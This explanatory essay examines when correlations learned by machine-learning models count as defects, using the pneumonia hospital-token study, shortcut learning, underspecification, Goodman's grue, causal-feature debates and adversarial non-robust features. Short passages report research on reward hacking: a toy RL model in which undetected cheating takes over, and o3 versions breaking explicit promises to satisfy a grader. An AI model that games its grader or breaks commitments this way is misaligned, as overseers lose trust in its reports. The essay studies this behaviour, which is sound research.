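# How to decide which correlations learned by an AI model are defects

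## What is an unintended correlation, and why might it not be a defect?

Machine learning produces computer programs, called models, whose behaviour comes from examples or scores instead of rules that a programmer wrote down. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model until it predicts the right answers or earns a high score. The model can pick up any pattern that helps it do this. An *unintended correlation* is a helpful pattern that the model's makers did not mean it to use. Engineers treat some unintended correlations as bugs and try to remove them. They tolerate others, and scientists have published a few as possible discoveries. *Defect* is a narrower term for a learned correlation that the model ought not to use by some stated standard, and people disagree about the standard.

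### A pneumonia detector and its hospitals

In a much-cited medical study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks (models built from many layers of simple arithmetic units) to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They gathered 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient network at Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained one network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new images from those two hospitals and on images from Indiana, a source it had not been trained on.

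They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 at the hospitals it was trained on and 0.815 at Indiana.

Much of the gap has a simple explanation. A rule that ignores the image and ranks each patient by the pneumonia rate of the hospital scored 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test. And when Zech and colleagues tested the network on each of those hospitals separately, where knowing the hospital is no help, it managed only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. So there is no sign that the network read Indiana's X-rays any worse than those of the hospitals it trained on. Its 0.931 came partly from telling two hospitals apart. (Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the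 0.815 is a loose estimate; the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.)

A second experiment tested this explanation. The researchers drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and held the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying each hospital's share of the cases. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The rise at the original hospitals is clear, but the fall at Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

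Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. These heatmaps came from the hospital-naming network, so they don't show what the pneumonia network used. Some later accounts nevertheless say that the pneumonia network used the token, including Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. Cropping out the token would probably have changed little, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least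 95% certainty.

### Five complaints about one model

It is hard to say exactly what is wrong with the pneumonia network, because there are several possible objections: the token is irrelevant to disease, the rule fails at other hospitals, no doctor would diagnose pneumonia that way, the makers never intended it, and patients could be harmed. Bell and Wang, who surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious", list all of these except the one about intent when discussing this same case. The word tends to obscure the differences between these objections. In statistics, a *spurious correlation* is an association that is not causal, but in machine learning the term is often used loosely for any association that somebody judges undesirable.

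Some of these complaints can apply when others don't. Suppose NIH and Mount Sinai had used the network only on their own patients, and their pneumonia rates had stayed the same. The rule would have kept working, so the complaint that it fails elsewhere would not apply. The token would still have been irrelevant to disease, and useless to a doctor at Mount Sinai, who already knows the hospital and wants to know which patient is ill.

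Zech and colleagues give a different example. Doctors often treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show a tube, and a network could learn to look for it. Because the treatment is common, this rule might work well at new hospitals, and the tube is relevant because it is there as a result of the disease. But the rule could still do harm in an emergency department, where the network could miss patients who haven't been treated yet, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

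Whether a doctor would use a correlation is also a separate question from whether it is a defect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the makers of a medical system may want it to improve on human performance, in which case departing from the doctor's method could be the goal. As for intent, no one individually chose the pneumonia network's 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, so its makers did not specifically intend most of what it learned, including whatever it learned about lungs.

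### How training selects features

A *feature* is any property of an input that a model can compute and use in its output, whether or not a person could name it. In an X-ray, a white patch in the lung is a feature, and so are the metal token and a faint trace of the hospital's image compression.

The pneumonia network learned by *supervised training*, which needs a collection of inputs x, each with a correct answer, or label, y. The model f turns each input into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ gives a penalty that grows as the prediction departs from the label. Training lowers the average penalty over all n examples:

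average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training changes every adjustable number in the model slightly, many thousands of times, in whichever direction reduces the average penalty. The formula for the penalty contains inputs, labels and predictions, but no term for lungs, hospitals or whether a feature is essential to the task. If recognising Mount Sinai lowers the average penalty, training strengthens the parts of the network that recognise it.

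Usually several rules would lower the loss equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted these pictures by shape, by position, or by number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the researchers moved the shapes.

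The *training distribution* is the range and relative frequency of the cases that the training examples come from. In the demonstration, these are stars in two corners and moons in the other two. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training cases and the ones a model is given later, such as a moon in a star's corner or an X-ray from Indiana. Without a shift, all three rules give the same answers, so a test can't show which one a model learned. Geirhos and colleagues use *shortcut* for a decision rule that does well on the usual tests but fails under harder or changed conditions.

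The rule a network learns depends both on how often a feature indicates the right label and on how easily the model can extract that feature from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these *predictivity* and *availability*. In one test, each image contained a square and a circle, and the colour of each gave a clue to the label. The square's clue was right 90% of the time. The researchers made the circle larger and its clue less reliable, then compared the network with the statistically best classifier, which also makes some use of the circle because the two clues were correlated. The network relied on the circle more than that classifier did. In related tests on artificial data, purely linear models showed little of this bias, but one layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. A large patch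 of background, or a hospital's signature spread across a whole X-ray, may have the same advantage over a small sign of disease.

*Reinforcement learning* works without correct answers to copy. The model tries an action, a reward function scores the result, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which the adjustment to an action's strength follows

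change ∝ p × (r − r̄)

where p is the probability of trying the action, r is its reward and r̄ is the model's current average reward. An action grows if it beats the average, and grows faster the more often the model already tries it. How the action earned its reward does not enter the formula. Geodesic imagined a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and can also cheat on all of them without detection, so that honest work earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. If the model starts out equally inclined to both, it ends up cheating. If cheating starts out rare, honest work takes over first, and cheating replaces it with enough further training. Geodesic offers this as an aid to intuition and not as proof about large language models.

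Reinforcement learning can also make a behaviour more common without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action, while a separate trait tended to accompany good actions. The trait became more common. When the researchers made it accompany bad actions instead, it became rarer. The trait was correlated with quality in roughly the way the metal token is correlated with pneumonia.

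A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters, and proxies are common in training. Mount Sinai's pneumonia labels came from software that read radiologists' reports and counted a report as positive if it raised pneumonia as a possibility. In reinforcement learning for language models, the proxy for good work is often an automatic grader's verdict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such training teaches a model to aim at that verdict. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty; the other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then did a coding task that it could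 finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after documents in which the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after the opposite documents. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. Because the two sets of documents differed only in what they taught about each party's preferences, these gaps are good evidence that the model's behaviour depended on what it believed about those preferences, and that this dependence grew during training.

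### Why "bug" needs a standard

Software engineers have a definition of a bug that fits these cases. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, defines a machine-learning bug as an imperfection that causes "a discordance between the existing and the required conditions". One can't find the discordance without knowing the required conditions. *Fairness Testing* (2022) applies the definition to fairness and adds that the required conditions depend on which definition of fairness the developers have adopted. Two teams with different definitions of fairness could therefore disagree about whether the same program has a bug without either making an error.

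A *specification* is whatever states what a system should do, such as a reward function, a test suite, a set of instructions or a written code of behaviour. It is easy to write one for a program that sorts names alphabetically, but not for a pneumonia detector. The X-ray network comfortably met its specification if that was a high AUC on new images from NIH and Mount Sinai combined, but not if it was to perform equally well at a hospital outside the training data, or to judge by the lungs alone.

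People sometimes welcome a correlation that nobody intended a model to learn. The company Prima Mente had trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Earlier research led the scientists to expect that the model would rely mainly on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) reports that when they examined the model's internal workings, they found it relied mainly on the length of the fragments. A simple classifier that used only fragment length reached an AUC of 0.78 on a separate group of 25 people, while one that used only methylation reached 0.55. Because the group was small, the 0.78 estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.95. The scientists presented fragment length as a candidate biomarker and began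 to check it in larger groups. They also warned that the pattern might be an *artefact*, produced by the way people collect or process data, or might reflect some other difference between the patients and the healthy volunteers.

People give five main reasons for calling a learned correlation a defect. The first is that the feature lacks the right kind of causal connection to the outcome. The second is that a person doing the same task would not recognise and use the feature. The third is that the correlation stops predicting the outcome when circumstances change. The fourth is that the people who built the model did not want it to use the correlation. The fifth is that using the correlation is unfair to the people the model judges, even where its predictions are accurate.

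## Can the data, or the causes behind them, settle which correlations are defects?

All five reasons depend on something beyond the training examples. The examples alone can't settle which correlations are defects, because many different rules fit both the training examples and the examples that engineers set aside for testing. Collecting more examples, testing the model on fresh ones, and discarding whatever fails is therefore not enough.

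### Many rules fit the same data

Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly. Curves through the same five dots on a graph can differ anywhere else. More examples from the same source mostly add dots in the same part of the graph.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemiology. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknown numbers: the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease, and the average time D for which they stay infectious. At the start, when nearly everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at

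growth rate = β − 1/D

The early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days equally well. Yet with the first pair of values, about 30% of the population has the disease at the peak, and with the second, less than 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

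A training procedure is *underspecified* when it could return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. This is different from having training data that reward the wrong rule. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around suspicious lesions, and one skin-cancer network came to rely heavily on the ink. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew that the photograph doesn't show, in which case a model needs it to get the best possible score on such photographs. With underspecification, a model that uses the ink and one that ignores it would score about equally well, and chance would determine which one training produced.

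D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to see how much such accidents matter. They changed only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details of training such as the network's starting values. On the ordinary test, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then used *stress tests*, test sets built to differ from the training data in one chosen respect. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary test was not clearly related to its score on the pixelated copies.

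The spread was much smaller on some other stress tests, such as brightened photographs (0.3 points). But it persisted in a larger network that was first trained on a far bigger image collection, although that network was more accurate on every test. Across 30 versions of this network, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

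The team found the same thing in language. They trained Google's BERT model from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did well, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The stress test measured whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for many other occupations. The team then compared these ratings with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlation was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others, so the models relied on gender to very different degrees, and the ordinary test showed little of this difference.

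Stress tests can therefore distinguish between models that ordinary tests can't, but someone has to choose which stress tests to run. Pixelation is an easy choice because a pixelated dog is still a dog. The occupation test is a less straightforward choice because American employment statistics confirm the correlation it looks for. Calling a model's reliance on that correlation a defect requires a view about when two sentences should count as similar, and more employment statistics won't provide one.

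### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1954) with an invented word, *grue*. Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, defines a thing as grue if it is green and first observed before 1 January 2000, or if it is blue and not observed before that date.

An object is grue if it is green and was observed before 2000, or if it is blue and was not observed before 2000. In 1999, every emerald that anyone had examined was both green and grue. If a generalisation gains support from each case that fits it, then "all emeralds are grue" had exactly as much support as "all emeralds are green". But the first generalisation predicts that an emerald first dug up in 2001 will be blue, and the second predicts that it will be green. Nobody expects a blue emerald, yet the record of past emeralds fits both generalisations perfectly,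 so the reason for expecting green has to come from something other than that record.

No stone changes colour in this example. Chart warns that some people instead define "grue" as green before 2000 and blue afterwards, and that some proposed solutions solve only that version of the problem.

Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, includes among the possible objections to "grue" that its definition mentions a date and that grue is not a natural property. Goodman answered the objection about dates by introducing a partner word, *bleen*, for things that are blue and first observed before 2000, or green and not observed until later. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", as "grue if first observed before 2000, and otherwise bleen". An appeal to simplicity has the same problem, because which rule is simpler depends on the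 words one starts with.

Goodman concluded that people are justified in *projecting* "green" (extending it to new cases) because they have often done so before. He called this *entrenchment*. W. V. Quine later appealed to natural kinds instead. Both answers rely on something besides how well a word fits the emeralds already seen.

A neural network also starts with something like a vocabulary, since its design and starting values make some features easier to extract than others. In the pictures of stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues used, "is a star" and "is in a corner where stars appear" picked out the same training images, and the network classified new images by the corner. Its makers could test for this by moving the star, whereas the gem dealer in 1999 can't examine an emerald from 2001. Data from new conditions eliminate some rules, but a person has to think of the conditions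 to vary, and there will always be other rules that agree on everything tried so far.

### What statisticians mean by "spurious"

Knowledge of causes looks like a good candidate for what the data lack. Emeralds owe their colour mainly to traces of chromium, and chromium doesn't behave differently in stones that people find later. (People learned this from past observations too, so Goodman's puzzle applies again at that level.)

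Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues shows how causal knowledge could help people choose between models that perform similarly. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that a model can swap one for another with little loss of accuracy, which also makes it hard to tell which of them affects the eye. The models used different variants from each of these clusters. They performed similarly on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, but their performance varied much more on a "non-British" group. A model's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (a correlation of 0.135). If geneticists knew which variants affect the eye, they would have a reason to prefer some of these models to others.

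*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) traces the statistical sense of "spurious" to Herbert Simon's work of 1954. Bell and Wang, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, list two ways in which a non-causal correlation can arise. It may be a coincidence in a limited sample, or a third factor may cause both of the things that vary together. On a popular view, the way to tell is to intervene. Two expressions mark the difference:

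P(Y | X = x): how often Y occurs among cases where X happens to be x

P(Y | do(X = x)): how often Y would occur if somebody set X to x

If the first varies with x and the second doesn't, the correlation between X and Y is entirely spurious.

Bell and Wang illustrate a common cause with tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Tides are largest around full moon and new moon, so very bright and very dark nights both tend to have large tides. Moonlight and tides don't affect each other, so lighting the beach with a floodlight would not raise the sea. The correlation is therefore spurious by the statistical definition, but a model that predicted the tide from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well, and would continue to do so as long as the moon's orbit stayed the same.

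They contrast this with an apparent link between the moon's phase and air pollution, which came from sampling error and disappeared in a new sample. Statisticians call both correlations spurious. Someone who only wants to forecast has good reason to discard the moon correlation but little reason to discard the other.

### Predicting a cause from its effects

A strict causal test would allow a model to use only the causes of whatever it predicts. Pneumonia causes the white patch on an X-ray, not the other way round, so the test would rule out diagnosing it from X-rays, along with every other diagnosis from symptoms. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) use illness and symptoms to make this point in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, where they argue that a model that uses only causes loses important information.

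One could relax the test to allow effects as well as causes, but it would still exclude moonlight, which does predict tides. It would also allow surgical ink, which is an effect of the cancer by way of the doctor's suspicion. The ink has the same drawback as the chest tube, because it is missing from patients no doctor has seen yet.

Whether a model can safely use an effect of what it predicts, such as a symptom of a disease, depends on whether the link between the two changes from one setting to the next. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) imagine predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms, then using the model on patients with different skin tones. The first symptom's link to the disease changes with skin tone, but the second symptom's link may not. If it doesn't, a model that uses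 both causes and the second symptom will carry over to the new patients, and could predict better than a model that uses only the causes. To judge this, one has to know both what causes what and which of those causal links will change in the new setting.

### Words that matter but don't suffice

In language, some features are called "spurious" even though they affect the right answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares the words "Titanic" and "not" in film reviews. Both may be correlated with a review's verdict. If search engines tend to return favourable reviews of famous films, "Titanic" will be correlated with praise. But replacing "Titanic" with another film's title does not change the verdict, whereas removing a "not" can reverse it.

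They make the difference exact with two probabilities, which they borrow from Pearl's work on causation:

- The *probability of necessity* takes examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature with something else.
- The *probability of sufficiency* takes examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

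The word "Titanic" is low on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" is high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because its effect depends on the words around it. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that every word may be somewhat spurious by this definition, since context can alter the effect of any word.

In their experiments, a model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor". The shared words matter, because replacing "doctor" with "teacher" in the second sentence breaks the implication. But they aren't enough, since "The doctor paid the actor" has the same words and doesn't follow. For comparison, the researchers added an irrelevant clue, "!!", to some examples, mostly ones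 labeled "neither".

They then removed each feature from a model's internal representation of a sentence. Removing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy. Removing the overlap between the two sentences caused a large drop in accuracy on the examples they tracked, where overlap was high but the first sentence didn't imply the second. Making every label equally common in the training data didn't make overlap harmless either. A model trained only on pairs with high overlap still did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the first sentence did imply the second. With the exclamation marks, it made little difference which group a model had trained on.

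The defect can lie in how a model uses a feature rather than in the feature itself. A model has to use the word "not", but it shouldn't predict a contradiction whenever the word appears. It is also hard to measure how much a model relies on such a rule. On sentence pairs that share many words but where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time in one test set and 93.6% in another. The first set contained constructions that were rare in training, so the model may have failed because of the grammar and not because it relied on word overlap.

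Another difficulty is that this causal test depends on human judgement. Necessity and sufficiency depend on what the label would have been for a sentence that isn't in the data. Joshi and colleagues say that a person has to work this out, either from knowledge of the subject or by reading the altered sentences. In a task like this one, the right label is largely whatever competent readers take the sentences to mean.

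### Do causal features carry over better?

The main practical argument for predicting from causes is that the predictions should stay accurate when conditions change. Suppose a dataset records every direct cause of an outcome Y, and the process by which those causes produce Y is the same everywhere. Then P(Y | causes) is also the same everywhere, however much the causes vary. A model built on them has the lowest possible worst-case error across arbitrarily large changes to the features, though another model may do better in any particular place.

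Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task they trained models on some populations and tested them on another. They sorted the features by consulting published research. For diabetes, the *causal* features included sex, education, marital status and past smoking, which almost certainly affect the disease and which the disease can hardly affect. The wider group of *arguably causal* features also included those that might both affect diabetes and be affected by it, such as obesity and diet. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as *anti-causal*, since diabetes makes them more likely.

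They trained about 42,000 models for the main results. In all 16 tasks, the models with every available feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the original populations and the new one. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less in the new population than the causal models' accuracy did. It fell more in only one task, where the causal model kept its accuracy steady by predicting the more common outcome. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new population. Special methods for learning causal or stable relationships, such as invariant risk minimisation, did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features.

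This is strong evidence against a strict causal filter for data of this kind, but the strict filter was very strict. Only 5 of 7,491 features passed it in the task of predicting deaths in hospital, and in seven tasks the causal models often did little more than predict the commoner outcome. The comparison with the arguably causal group is a fairer test of the idea, and it is much closer. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on eight of the datasets. These are the average accuracies in new populations for the three most accurate methods:

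| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Training for the worst-off group | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |

Nearly all of the gain came from including features that might be causes. Including the rest changed accuracy by at most a little over one point, and slightly lowered it for two of the three methods.

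Reddy and colleagues attribute the causal features' poor performance to *hidden confounders*, unrecorded factors that affect both the features and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. Because policies vary between states, the link between income and food stamps varies too, even though income does affect who receives them. Features that contain some information about the policies can then help a model, whether or not they are causes. Such features helped on artificial data with a hidden factor built in. The evidence from the real datasets is indirect. The researchers inferred hidden factors from the way the data shifted between populations, and asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest what they might be.

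Machlanski and colleagues replied to Nastl and Hardt directly. Looking at three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they noticed that many features in the causal group were among those whose link to the outcome had changed most between populations. Birthplace and race did this in the task of predicting income. Many non-causal features had hardly changed at all. To show why this matters, they generated artificial data from the formula

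y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is a cause of y, r is a set of non-causal features, and s controls how those features relate to y. In training, s was 1. When it stayed at 1 in the test, the model with all features won. When it switched to −1, reversing every non-causal relationship, the model with only x won.

On this account, Nastl and Hardt's datasets don't contain the kind of change that would make causal features useful, and the features they called causal were either misclassified or confounded. Machlanski and colleagues add that Nastl and Hardt should have checked that the features were stable before including them. That would be a fairer test of the theory, but it would make the theory much less useful in practice, because an engineer who can already check which features are stable doesn't need to know which ones are causes. Nastl and Hardt say they don't dispute the theory, only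 how often its assumptions hold in data like theirs.

Two other papers suggest that the usual tests can miss a model's reliance on spurious features. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) found that most of the leading benchmarks they examined seem to lack the shifts that would expose this reliance. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that averaging results over a mixed test set can hide groups of cases where the reliance does harm.

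Causal knowledge has been more useful for giving some features priority than for excluding others. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that constructs new features for a model, giving priority to those with a plausible causal role but still allowing others. On American census data, it kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance when the researchers moved it from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three moves, a leading system that used only correlation did worse than a model with no constructed features. The study compared ways of constructing features, so its results don't contradict Nastl and Hardt's advice to keep all the original ones.

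Kostin and colleagues worked out when causal knowledge can help, for linear models and a user who has a few labelled examples from the new population. Causal knowledge supplies a short list of candidate models, and the user picks the best one using the new examples. If two candidates differ in average error by Δ, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ new examples. With fewer, no method can do so reliably, and the causal knowledge may bring no benefit. Causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a great deal, because large shifts produce large differences between candidates.

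### Forecasting, intervening and explaining

For forecasting, then, the lack of a causal link is a reason to ask whether a correlation will last, but it isn't enough to make the correlation a defect. Causation matters more when people want to change the outcome. A clinic looking for undiagnosed diabetes can sensibly use high blood pressure as a clue. A health ministry trying to prevent diabetes would be wrong to conclude from the same model that lowering blood pressure would prevent it, because in Nastl and Hardt's classification diabetes influences blood pressure, not the reverse.

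The strict causal test is close to the right one for the ministry's purpose. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023) shows that a model built on all the direct causes of an outcome can also estimate what would happen if someone changed one cause and held the others fixed. In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a model with causal constraints predicted less accurately than an unconstrained one on familiar data. But it predicted more accurately once the correlations among the features had changed, and clinicians could read its results as causal effects.

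Explaining a disease also requires correlations that reflect its causes. The length of DNA fragments in blood might help detect Alzheimer's disease without playing any part in causing it. A screening programme could still use this correlation if it held up in larger groups of patients, but a company looking for a drug target could not rely on it, because changing the length of the fragments might not affect the disease.

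## Are predictive patterns that people cannot see bugs?

People can see or measure fragment length, surgical ink and chest tubes once somebody points them out. Image networks also use patterns that people can't see, even when they know where to look. Much of the evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs that somebody has changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them. A network that correctly labels a photograph "dog" may confidently label it "frog" after a change too small to notice.

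Attackers find these changes with the same mathematics used to train networks, but they adjust the picture instead of the network. In the standard attack, *projected gradient descent*, the attacker changes the pixels in many small steps to lower the penalty on a wrong label. If a step moves the picture more than a small limit ε from the original, the attacker pulls it back to the limit. The altered picture often *transfers*, meaning other networks misclassify it too.

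Researchers at first explained adversarial examples mostly as accidents. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) reviews several of these explanations. One is overfitting, in which a network fits the quirks of its training pictures and can end up with a boundary between classes that runs very close to real pictures. Another is the number of pixels, which gives an attacker so many directions to try that almost any boundary will be close in one of them. A third is that networks respond almost linearly to small changes, which lets many tiny changes add up. On all these views, the change that makes a network label a dog as a frog need not have anything to do with frogs. If overfitting was the cause, better training might remove the problem without reducing accuracy.

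Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many attacks work by altering patterns that predict the label in both the training set and new pictures.

### A useful feature that a tiny change can reverse

Their definitions use a task with two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1. A feature f turns a picture x into a number, on a scale where its average is 0 and its variance is 1. It is *useful* if it is correlated with the label:

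E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over the training distribution. The feature is *robustly useful* if some correlation survives the worst change δ that an attacker may make to each picture:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature* passes the first test and fails the second.

For example, suppose half the pictures show cats (labeled +1), half show dogs (labeled −1), and a network can measure two features. Ear shape has a value of +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label's in 80% of pictures. A faint stripe in the fur has a value of only +0.01 or −0.01, but its sign matches the label's in 95%. Dividing the stripe's value by 0.01 puts both features on the same scale. The usefulness of ear shape is then 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6, and that of the stripe is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

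Now let an attacker shift each raw measurement by up to 0.02. On the common scale, this moves ear shape by 0.02 and the stripe by 2. For linear features like these, as Goh (2019) shows in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, the worst-case usefulness is the ordinary usefulness minus the largest shift:

| Feature | Usefulness | Largest shift | Worst-case usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
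| Stripe | 0.9 | 2 | −1.1 |

The stripe is the better guide to ordinary pictures, but under attack it gives the wrong answer every time. Ordinary training would favour it anyway, because the loss doesn't depend on how easily somebody could alter a feature. *Adversarial training* accounts for this by finding the worst allowed change to a picture at each step and training the network on the changed version, so relying on the stripe increases the loss.

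### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Nobody can list a real network's features this neatly, so Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea by changing the training pictures. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and trucks.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that tried to remove the non-robust features from training pictures. The researchers took an adversarially trained network and treated the values in its last layer before the output as its features. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until its feature values matched those of the training picture, then gave it the training picture's label. Because the unaltered picture had nothing to do with that label, only the adversarially trained network's features should have predicted it.

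They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. It was right on 85.4% of normal test pictures and 48.2% of pictures under a weak attack. A network trained the same way on the original pictures scored 95.3% and 4.5%. The training pictures must therefore account for part of the vulnerability, but not all of it, since a network with full adversarial training scored 82.5% under the same attack.

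The other experiment kept the non-robust features and made the visible ones useless or misleading. For each training picture, the researchers chose a target class, made a tiny adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the picture to that class, and relabelled the picture to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

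They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, what a person could see in a picture gave almost no clue to its new label. With fixed targets, every class moved to the next one on the list, so all the dogs became "frogs" and all the frogs became "horses". Here the visible content predicted the new label perfectly, but a network that learned from it would get the test pictures wrong. The table shows accuracy on normal test pictures, for CIFAR-10 and for a nine-class version of ImageNet:

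| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the other set. The fixed-target result is more surprising because the network could have followed an easy visible rule but mostly didn't. Its CIFAR-10 answers scored only 16.2% against the shifted labels, under which "frog" is the right answer for a dog. As a control, the researchers made the alterations with an adversarially trained network, which makes little use of non-robust features. A network trained on the resulting images followed the visible content, scoring 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the true ones.

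Overfitting can't explain these results. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the reason in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a later reply to comments on the paper. If a network put a large weight on a feature that predicts nothing in natural pictures, an attacker could change the network's answer by nudging that feature. But a second network trained on the attacked pictures would learn to rely on the same worthless feature, and would then fail on natural ones. The second networks did not fail, so the attacks must have added something to the pictures that also occurs in natural pictures of frogs and dogs.

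Other researchers have reproduced the effect, although its size varies. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 46.8% and 21.9%. All four figures are well above chance.

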